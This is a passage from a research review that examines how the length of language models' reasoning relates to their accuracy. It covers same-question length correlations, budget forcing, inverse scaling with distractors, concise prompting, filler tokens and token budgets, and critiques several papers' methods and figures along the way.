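Su and colleagues compared ten answers per question and found that accuracy peaked among the four shortest for both models on both datasets. The peak was at the shortest answer for DeepScaleR on MATH, the second-shortest for DeepScaleR on GSM8K and R1-Distill-1.5B on MATH, and the fourth-shortest for R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K. The low cap may have pushed these peaks towards shorter answers by cutting off the longest ones. *Don't Overthink it* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) reported that the shortest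 chain of thought for a question was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest.

#### Models without reasoning training

The gap in length between right and wrong answers to the same question seems to occur mainly in reasoning models. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated 100 answers per question with reasoning models and 256 with general-purpose ones, on mathematics, science and programming problems. They calculated the difference in average length for each question, then averaged it over the questions. Reasoning models' wrong answers were longer than their right ones, especially on AIME. GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen and Llama models without reasoning training showed little difference, except for the small Llama-3.1-8B on AIME.

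The size of this contrast is hard to judge because the measure is an absolute difference in length. A model whose answers are all a few hundred tokens long cannot show a gap of thousands, however closely length and accuracy are related. For the same reason, the gap should be widest on AIME, where reasoning models write most. Wang and colleagues also grouped answers by relative length, which avoids this problem. On MATH, the reasoning models' shorter answers were clearly more accurate at the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

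#### Questions that a model sometimes solves

*To Think or Not to Think* tested three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and found that length matters mainly on questions a model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. This is partly due to how the study grouped the questions, because when a model solves a question more than 75% or less than 25% of the time, accuracy has little room to vary with length or anything else.

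The peak near the average length of right answers also needs careful interpretation, because the method would produce some peak at a middle length even if right and wrong answers came from the same distribution of lengths. *To Think or Not to Think* expressed each answer's length as its distance from the average length of the right answers to that question, in units of those answers' standard deviation. When only a few answers are right, they fall close to zero more or less automatically because they determine the average, while wrong answers can lie anywhere. Feng and colleagues' result in favour of shorter chains does not have this bias, because they used the average length of all the answers to a question.

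### How a bad start makes an answer long

Even among answers to the same question, a bad start can make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong. Suppose that in 60% of its attempts at a question, a model finds a good approach immediately, writes 4,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40%, it starts badly, notices the problem after 4,000 tokens, starts again and writes another 4,000. These attempts are right 60% of the time. Length and accuracy are negatively correlated here, with the short answers 30 points more accurate than the long ones, but the extra tokens still help. The model's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Stopping every attempt at 4,000 tokens would reduce it by 24 points, to 54%, because the bad starts would produce no right answers.

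Zeng and colleagues found that the number of times a model wrote "wait" rose almost in proportion to the length of its answer. Wang and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", along with hedges such as "perhaps" and "might". Both kinds of word appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones to the same question, even after adjusting for length. A model may write "wait" when it needlessly double-checks a correct result or when it discovers a real mistake, and a count does not distinguish the two.

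In some models, a negative correlation between length and accuracy may also arise because extra reasoning turns right answers into wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues removed the final answer from finished AIME solutions and prompted the models to keep reasoning. The models corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 10% of cases, and QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The larger distilled models and LIMO did the opposite, but stopped improving after about ten rounds.

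### Answers that follow the same plan

If wrong answers are longer because of bad starts and changes of approach, then longer and shorter answers that take the same approach should be equally accurate. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this with 25 models in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They had each model generate many answers to each question, then paired a shorter answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan, leaving both unedited. They then subtracted the accuracy of the shorter answers from that of the longer ones.

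They used another language model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to decide whether two answers shared a plan. They masked the numbers in both answers so that an arithmetic slip would not make the plans look different. For the MATH-500 results, they also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the pairs. The table gives the longer answers' advantage in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

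| Models | Qwen3 as judge | Claude Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Carrying out a plan at greater length made almost no difference to accuracy for the independently trained reasoning models, which include Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Mistral's Magistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Without the matching, the correlation between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode was −0.252.

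Longer answers were slightly more accurate in DeepSeek's distilled models. Wang and Reid found no such effect in models that others had trained from the same base with the same teacher and method, so they treat it as specific to the weights DeepSeek released. On GSM8K, where they tested about 13 models, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model's longer answers were 4.6 points more accurate. Longer answers on GSM8K were also more accurate in some models without reasoning training, including Mistral-7B, where the difference was 7.9 points.

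#### What the additional text contained

Wang and Reid had a language model label the extra text in each longer answer without telling it which answer was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer answer was right than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer answer was right, both in DeepSeek's models and in the independently trained ones. Word counts made without a language model were consistent with these results.

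This fits the theoretical argument that extra tokens help when they catch errors. However, the correlation does not show that successful checks make answers more accurate, because a model that can solve a problem is also more likely to be able to verify the result.

#### How much the judging limits the result

Changing the judge shifts the estimates by about as much as the effects themselves. For models without reasoning training, the difference moved from slightly positive to clearly negative when Opus replaced Qwen3 as judge. For the independently trained models, it stayed within a point of zero under both judges, so that result looks more secure. Opus also agreed fairly closely with Qwen3 on the pairs from DeepSeek's models, rejecting only 6.4% of those Qwen3 had accepted.

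The two judges could still share a bias. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer can move the estimate away from zero. If a judge tends to classify the plans as different when one answer contains a conceptual error, it removes many of those pairs, and the estimated difference shrinks towards zero whatever the effect of length. On GSM8K, Wang and Reid first required both answers to perform the same operations in the same order of dependence. MATH-500 has too much symbolic algebra for that check, so the result there depends entirely on the judges.

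Matching on plans also narrows the question, because an answer that abandons one approach and succeeds with another will rarely match a shorter answer that used only one. Yet trying a second approach may be the most valuable use of extra tokens, and abandoning a good one may be the most harmful. The near-zero difference means that wordiness within a fixed approach hardly matters, but it does not show whether a model should use more tokens to look for a better approach.

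### Rewriting the same reasoning at greater length

Wang and Reid also changed the wording directly by having a language model rewrite solutions from four models, producing a concise and a verbose version of each with the same steps. A concise version might be "6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9", while the verbose one explains that someone has six toys, gets eight more and gives five away. They masked the numbers, gave one version to the model that had written the original solution, and asked it to complete the answer.

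Across eight benchmarks and four models, the verbose version helped in 25 of 32 combinations according to at least one of two methods for checking that the versions were equivalent, which is a generous criterion. It helped in 20 according to the language-model judge, the method that covered all eight benchmarks. The typical gain was 1 to 4 points, and many individual results were compatible with no effect. A few differences were much larger. OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points on a task of joining letters, while Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 points on tracking coin flips.

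The masking probably contributes to the gains. With its numbers hidden, "6 + 8 = 14" is reduced to a plus sign and an equals sign, but the verbose version still mentions someone acquiring and giving away toys. In a stress test with more aggressive masking, the verbose advantage was typically about three times as large. Wang and Reid conclude that the wording carries useful information. A simpler explanation is that a longer description loses less when part of it is missing. If so, the result says little about ordinary answers, where the numbers are visible.

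#### Filler of similar length

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid tested whether extra words help six models on GSM8K regardless of their content. They took reference solutions, removed the final step and had a language model rewrite them at several lengths, from about 19 to 285 words. They also padded a copy of the 19-word version to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. The six models then read one version and gave the answer.

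The 19-word solutions raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, depending on the model. Padding them with filler changed accuracy by −2.5 to +1.1 points in five of the six models and raised it by 4.9 points in the sixth, Mistral-7B. Solutions with 139 words of real reasoning, the closest in length to the padded ones, were more accurate than the padded ones in every model, by 2 to 25 points. Mistral-7B therefore gained about 5 points from filler, compared with 30 from the longer reasoning, and the other models gained little or nothing from filler.

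These results agree with Li and colleagues' construction, in which tokens are useful because they store intermediate results. But the models here read text that someone else had written, and nobody had trained them to use filler for computation. More real reasoning did not always help either. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common knowledge, the verbose versions lowered accuracy by about 4 points in two of four models.

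### Choosing and checking answers by length

When a model has already produced several answers to a question, the shorter ones are often more likely to be correct. This correlation can help in choosing among them even if length itself does not affect accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues combined this with majority voting. Their method, Shortest Majority Vote, groups a model's solutions by final answer and gives each group the score

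sᵢ = cᵢ / log lᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of solutions with that answer and lᵢ is their average length. The answer with the highest score wins. Because the logarithm grows slowly, length mostly breaks near-ties. Five solutions averaging 3,000 tokens beat six solutions only if the six average more than about 14,900 tokens. With two solutions that disagree, the method simply picks the shorter.

They tested it on 90 AIME problems, with these accuracies in percent:

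| Model | Majority vote, 2 answers | Shorter of 2 | Majority vote, 16 answers | Shortest of 16 | Shortest Majority Vote, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8 | 62.2 | 72.9 | 62.0 | 73.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9 | 60.4 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 26.2 | 42.2 |
| QwQ | 41.8 | 40.2 | 51.3 | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| LIMO | 56.7 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 62.2 | 70.0 |

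Length helps most when there is little other evidence about which answer is correct. A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two answers, and picking the shorter one raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points for four of the five models. With 16 answers, agreement between them is far more informative than length. Taking the shortest of 16 was 7 to 14 points worse than a majority vote, and hardly better than taking the shorter of two. Adding length to the vote changed accuracy by −0.5 to +2.2 points. Zeng and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but one AIME problem is worth 1.1 points, so most of the differences amount to about one problem or less.

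Leaving the longest attempts unfinished can also save computation. Hassid and colleagues' method, short-m@k, starts k attempts in parallel, stops all of them as soon as m have finished reasoning, and takes a majority vote among those m. With m = 1, it matched or beat ordinary majority voting at small token budgets and used up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. With m = 3, it did better than majority voting at every budget they tried and took up to a third less time.

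Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that a user with only one answer can treat unusual length as a reason to check it. Wang and colleagues tried to predict errors from the frequency of hedges and words such as "wait", without using length. Their classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for two distilled models. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were right. If 76% of the answers were right, labelling every answer as right would also score 0.86.

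In Zhai and colleagues' data, checking the longest fifth of DeepSeek-R1's answers would find 42 of its 91 errors (46%), compared with about 20% from checking a random fifth. Some of those 42 may be cut-off answers that are easy to spot anyway. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, checking the longest fifth would find 21 of 85 errors (25%), hardly better than chance.

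## Experiments that force a model to reason for longer or shorter

Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 reasoning traces, on 30 AIME problems. When they forced the model to reason for longer or shorter, by making it continue or cutting it off, accuracy rose with length. They also selected answers by length, generating attempts until every problem had one below a token limit, and found that accuracy fell as the limit rose.

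They attribute the first result to attempts that start with a wrong approach. On one problem they inspected, the model went straight to the correct approach in the attempt under 4,000 tokens, but backtracked a lot in the attempt under 8,000.

Researchers have several ways to change length, and each changes something else as well.

| Method | What the researcher does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
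| Cutting off | Inserts the marker that ends the reasoning | The model has to answer from unfinished work |
| Extending | Blocks that marker and adds a word such as "Wait" | The word suggests that something may be wrong |
| Prompting | Asks for more or less reasoning | The model may write in an unfamiliar style or treat the question as harder |
| Filler | Puts meaningless tokens before the answer | The extra tokens contain no intermediate results |

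### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues call the first two methods budget forcing. In their example, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. When "Wait" is appended to its output, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

Extending the reasoning in this way raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, at about 7,300 reasoning tokens per problem. The test had 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers. The researchers blocked the end of the reasoning two, four and six times, and the improvement had levelled off by six.

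The added word matters too. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end twice and varied what followed (accuracy in percent):

| Added text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no blocking | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| None | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

When the model was kept from ending its reasoning but no word was added, accuracy did not improve on any of the three tests and fell by 2.8 points on MATH-500. Any benefit from "Wait" therefore seems to come from the prompt to recheck and not from the extra length alone, though most of these differences amount to only a few questions.

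Asking s1-32B for a certain length worked poorly. When the prompt set a token limit, the model stayed within it in only 40% of runs, because it could not reliably count tokens even after being trained to. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the rise in accuracy with length in such experiments to cutting the model off early. A model does worse when it has to answer before it has finished reasoning, so accuracy rises as the limit approaches the length the model would have chosen. Adding "Wait" to extend the reasoning past that length sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. On most problems the answer rarely changed, and on some the model switched back and forth between answers.

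*Budget Internalization* (2026) found a similar result with a newer model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens. The test discarded the model's answers and made it continue after the word "Wait". Before that training, the model's accuracy had risen with length. Making it continue used more tokens but did not restore that pattern.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

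Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" far beyond the point where Muennighoff and colleagues stopped. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Accuracy first rose and then fell in every case.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally wrote 385 reasoning tokens per GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% at 15,980. On MATH-500, it normally wrote 2,657 tokens per problem and got 83.2% right. Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points at 4,983 tokens but fell to 78.3% at 16,109.

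These experiments show that forcing a model to keep reasoning can make its answers worse. But the steepest fall comes from conditions that rarely occur when models reason on their own. A small model was made to write about 40 times its normal amount on school mathematics, with new text suggesting doubt added each time it would otherwise stop.

#### The spread of answers

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve with a simple probabilistic model. Think of an answer as a point on a line. The language model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance v, and the reward for an answer follows a bell curve with variance w, centred on the right answer. If the two centres are a distance d apart, the expected reward is

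E = 1/√(2π(v + w)) · exp(−d²/(2(v + w)))

In this account, extra thinking increases v and leaves everything else alone. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of E to zero gives v + w = d², so the best variance is

v\* = d² − w

With d = 2 and w = 1, the expected reward is 0.054 when the answers have no spread (v = 0). It peaks at 0.121 when v = 3, then falls to 0.086 at v = 16 and 0.039 at v = 100. Similarly, if a rifle's sights are misaligned, a slightly unsteady hand will score some hits that a steady one would miss, but a very unsteady hand scatters the shots too widely. If d² is no greater than w, the answers are already centered close enough to the target that more spread only lowers the expected reward.

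Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from "Wait" come largely from randomness, not better reasoning. However, their formula assumes this, because it keeps the centre of the distribution fixed and so cannot represent a model that finds and corrects a mistake. It also treats answers near the correct one as nearly right, whereas an AIME answer of 219 earns no credit if the correct answer is 220. Finally, the formula cannot explain why, in an experiment on models trained to write at different lengths, the most common answer kept improving with length.

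To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model's answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, and had reached 3.0 by the time accuracy had fallen.

The highest entropy values are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. If 78.3% of the answers to a question are right, an entropy of 3.0 means the remaining 21.7% must be spread over more than 1,000 wrong answers, even if the unit is bits. The measure therefore probably counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Entropy rose along with the errors, but a confused model would also give more varied answers, so the measurement does not show that the wider spread of answers caused the curve.

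#### Several short attempts instead

As an alternative, Ghosal and colleagues divided the tokens among independent attempts and took a majority vote. On GSM8K, using 16,000 tokens this way raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.1 points over its normal reasoning, while using them for one attempt extended with "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points. At 385 tokens each, about 41 normal attempts fit within 16,000 tokens.

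Muennighoff and colleagues had favoured a single long attempt because a majority vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not match s1-32B. But s1-32B had extra training, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of using tokens for one long attempt instead of many separate ones. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same model and found that separate attempts were better than forced continuation. However, forced continuation is a weaker baseline than a model trained to use a long chain of thought.

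### Right answers that a model abandons

If extra reasoning lowers accuracy, some answers must change from right to wrong. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked how answers changed as they raised the token budget from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. They used budget forcing to test s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

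| Budget (tokens) | Distilled R1 | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The large early gains come mostly from giving the model enough tokens to finish. The later decline is small, at 0.9 points (about half a problem) for the distilled R1 and 1.8 points (about one problem) for s1-32B. On MATH-500, the best budget rose from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest, as theories of a best length predict.

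Zhou and colleagues also count answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and report that the harmful changes outnumber the helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens. These counts cannot be correct as described. Each is supposed to cover every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, but the paper reports 31 harmful changes from 1,000 tokens onwards and 79 from 12,000 onwards, although the first range contains the second. The turning point also conflicts with the measured accuracy, which kept rising until 12,000 tokens.

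In 54 of 80 examined cases where a right answer became wrong, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one of these, it had correctly answered 220 to a counting problem by 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had decided that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a second valid method and made an error, and in the remaining 10 its text became repetitive and unfocused.

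Budget forcing may have caused some of this, since adding "Wait" prompts a model to reconsider its answer. Zhou and colleagues reply that accuracy also fell with length when the distilled R1 chose its own length. But 78% of the long answers were to problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500, so the difficulty of the problems could explain that drop.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for answers that models reached and then abandoned, without making the models reason for longer. Like Zhai and colleagues, they cut finished reasoning after every step and made the model answer at each point. Their main tests used five models that reason about images. On one benchmark, the model VL-Rethinker got 62.7% right without reasoning and 63.0% with its usual reasoning. Stopping each time at the first right answer would have given 76.7%.

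Stopping a model when it reaches the right answer requires already knowing that answer, and lucky guesses also count as right answers. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main cause of the losses, because models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where guessing is easier. Ordinary early-stopping methods shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these losses.

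### Questions with distractions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to worsen performance. They tested three Claude models from Anthropic, three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three open models (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1).

The simplest task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors separate the statement from the question, and these are either statements involving numbers and probabilities or snippets of Python code. In another task, the model estimates a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from details such as study time, sleep and stress. A third consists of 200 zebra puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out, for example,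 who occupies which position.

#### Two designs

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length using two designs. In the controlled design, they told the Claude and open models to use all of a given number of reasoning tokens, and they used OpenAI's effort settings for its models. They then compared average accuracy across the requested budgets. Actual reasoning length rose only modestly with the requested budget.

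In the natural design, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning length. They generated five answers per question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy across the ranks. Because this design doesn't control length, it can't show whether confusion caused both the longer answers and the errors. Zeng and colleagues' ranking of repeated answers has the same limitation.

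The controlled design avoids this problem because each point averages all the answers for a requested budget, including those in which the model got confused. However, the instruction may change more than the length. A model told to use thousands of tokens to count two pieces of fruit may answer as if it were a trick question.

This table shows what happened to accuracy as reasoning became longer:

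| Model | Counting with number distractors, controlled | Same, natural | Zebra puzzles, controlled | Same, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Fell | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fell | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| o3-mini | No clear change | No clear change | Rose | Fell |
| o4-mini | Rose | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| o3 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Fell |
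| Qwen3-32B | Rose | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| QwQ-32B | Rose | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | Fell | No clear change | Fell |

#### Counting

The best evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy comes from the Claude models. In both designs, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions with number distractors was nearly 100% with little or no reasoning and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. With code distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled design. In their reasoning, the models first focused on the distractors, then considered the simple answer, and finally returned to the distractors.

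In a third version, Gema and colleagues told the models that they did not have to use the whole token budget. The Claude models' accuracy still fell with number distractors, so the instruction to use every token does not fully explain the drop.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural design. It did not fall this way when the prompt requested more reasoning, so the 40-point drop is weak evidence of how longer reasoning affects R1. For o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two designs.

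Distractors were harmful when they looked like material for a calculation. Philosophical remarks about apples, or statements about cognitive biases, lowered accuracy by 2 points at most. Questions that resembled familiar puzzles also caused errors. Gema and colleagues imitated the birthday paradox by giving the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 recognised the paradox, tried to solve it and did worse with longer reasoning.

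#### Grades and zebra puzzles

On the grades task, several models predicted less accurately when they reasoned for longer, though Qwen3-32B improved. Opus 4 gave less weight to study time, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and more to sleep and stress. With 8 or 16 examples of real students in the prompt, the decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini. The extra reasoning had apparently led models to make plausible but wrong assumptions, which the examples could correct.

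The results of the two designs differ most on the zebra puzzles. In the natural design, all nine models did worse on their longer answers. In the paper's summary of the controlled design, no model showed a clear fall and four improved. The paper's main text is not entirely consistent with that summary, because it describes a pronounced fall for R1 in the controlled design and describes the two Claude 4 models as improving, declining and then recovering.

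Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose their own length, and that an explicit budget may discourage aimless exploration. A simpler explanation is that models reason for longer when they are confused. The researchers' reading of the answers fits this. In the shortest answers, the models tracked the clues systematically, while in the longest they tested many hypotheses and questioned earlier deductions. Some of the longest attempts may also have hit the cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens. The researchers estimate that the largest puzzles need about 6,400 tokens, but that assumes no backtracking.

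*Know When to Stop* (2026) provides some independent support for the role of confusion. It examined 960 attempts at AIME problems by Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model. Among attempts of similar length, the wrong ones recalculated numbers more often and, to a lesser extent, contradicted themselves more often.

#### Where the fall does not appear

Gema and colleagues saw no sign of inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks. They used the controlled design to test Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant information added. Accuracy barely changed with reasoning length. Accuracy also mostly stayed flat or rose on nine tasks where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones.

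This does not contradict the fall that Ghosal and colleagues found on GSM8K, because the experiments covered different ranges of output length. Gema and colleagues' models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems even when prompted to write more, while Ghosal and colleagues forced a much smaller model to write up to about 16,000.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural design on more realistic tasks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others, one of which tested agents in a simulated shop. When the researchers added misleading passages that resembled relevant ones, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark. The distractors also made the models write more. These results agree with Gema and colleagues' but share the natural design's weakness.

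### Asking for less

Other experiments test the effect of length by prompting models to reason more briefly. If models usually write more than a problem requires, these prompts should save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason step by step but concisely. Responses to multiple-choice questions became 48.7% shorter on average, and accuracy barely changed overall, but GPT-3.5's performance on mathematics dropped by 27.69%.

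Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) went further in *Chain of Draft*, asking for at most five words per reasoning step and including hand-written examples of the style in the prompt. They compared these drafts with ordinary chains of thought and with immediate answers on GSM8K, both with and without the examples.

| Model and prompt | Immediate answer | Draft | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 53.3% (1 token) | 91.1% (44) | 95.4% (205) |
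| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 64.6% (1) | 91.4% (40) | 95.8% (190) |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.9% (2) | 84.4% (76) | 94.8% (278) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 61.9% (5) | 65.5% (74) | 90.4% (249) |

With examples, about 40 tokens provided most of the benefit of 200, but accuracy fell by about 4 points, which roughly doubled the number of wrong answers. On easier tasks, the drafts lost less accuracy or none. Both models solved every coin-flip tracking problem at both lengths, and on questions about sports Claude was more accurate with 14 tokens (97.3%) than with 189 (93.2%).

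Without examples, Claude's drafts on GSM8K were longer than with them (74 tokens against 40) but 26 points less accurate, so length cannot explain the drop. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this style during training and need examples to produce useful drafts. Models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters also lost more accuracy when they used drafts. Even with examples, Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.1% with drafts and 59.1% with ordinary reasoning.

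Training a model on its own shorter correct answers can avoid the unfamiliar style. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that this training led Qwen3.5-4B to use 57% as many tokens as the original model, with accuracy within 2 points. The same method reduced token use by only 1% to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much less.

#### A large gain from brevity

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 older open models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then asked seven of the models to answer those 115 problems briefly, for example in fewer than 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose 26.3 points, from 40.2% to about 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points.

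Much of this gain probably comes from how the problems were selected. Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done unusually badly with the standard prompt, so almost any change of prompt was likely to help them. A fair test would apply the brevity prompt to all 1,485 problems, or compare it with a different prompt that leaves length unchanged. When he asked for answers with no reasoning, accuracy fell in both groups, which suggests that some of the reasoning was useful.

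#### Longer worked examples

In an early experiment, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed the worked examples in the prompt instead of the instruction. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, they lengthened or shortened the reasoning in those examples while trying to keep the information the same. Longer examples considerably improved accuracy on several datasets, and shorter ones reduced it. Even examples with incorrect reasoning could help if they were long enough. Simple tasks needed fewer steps than complex ones.

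The incorrect examples probably helped by showing the model how finely to divide its work, since they could not have helped by supplying correct facts. This matters most for models that do not reason at length on their own. Longer examples also lengthen the input, so the experiment does not isolate output length. In a later rewriting experiment, Wang and Reid found that wordier versions of the same steps typically produced gains of only a few points.

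### Tokens without content

Filler tokens come closest to testing length alone, since a row of dots adds tokens but no reasoning. The dots still add some computation, because at each one the network can process the question again and store the result internally for later tokens to use. However, they carry no results back to the first layer, so they allow more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of dependent steps.

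*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that small transformers could learn to use filler dots in place of a chain of thought on certain artificial tasks, but only with training designed for this. When the training data mixed filler with reasoning whose steps depended on the particular problem, filler gave no benefit on the longer problems. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler.

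Some newer models are more accurate when given filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems without any reasoning. Adding filler, such as a count from 1 upwards, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With 50 counting tokens, Kimi K2's accuracy at recalling two facts and adding them rose from 27.3% to 35.6%. DeepSeek V3's rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. Filler helped when placed between the question and the answer, but not before the question. This is expected if the models use the extra positions to work on the question, because a transformer of this kind cannot use later text when processing earlier positions.

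The effect of filler depends heavily on the task and the type of filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every type of filler improved Qwen3-235B's performance on a variable-counting task, but none improved it on an arithmetic task. On four-digit multiplication, where the model could reach about 90% accuracy without filler, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero. Filler never matched the performance of an ordinary chain of thought.

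## What larger token budgets buy

The strongest evidence that more tokens help comes from raising the limit on how many a model may use. An early example came in 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 with graphs showing that accuracy on AIME problems rose steadily with test-time compute (redrawn by Raschka). In the same year, Snell and colleagues showed that a small model with more test-time compute can sometimes match a much larger one, and that the best way to use the compute depends on how hard the question is.

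Unlike budget forcing, a larger token budget allows a model to write more but does not make it do so.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Graphs of accuracy against tokens usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances multiply the number of tokens by the same factor. The range of token use is too wide to show clearly on an ordinary axis. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that the larger of two test runs used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller.

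A straight line on such a graph has the equation

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ T

where T is the number of tokens and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If b is 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 10 points and costs 9,000 tokens. The next 10 points cost 90,000 tokens, and the 10 after that cost 900,000. Doubling the budget adds about 3 points wherever it starts. A line that looks like steady progress therefore means that each further point costs more than the last. It must also flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

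### The AI Security Institute's tests

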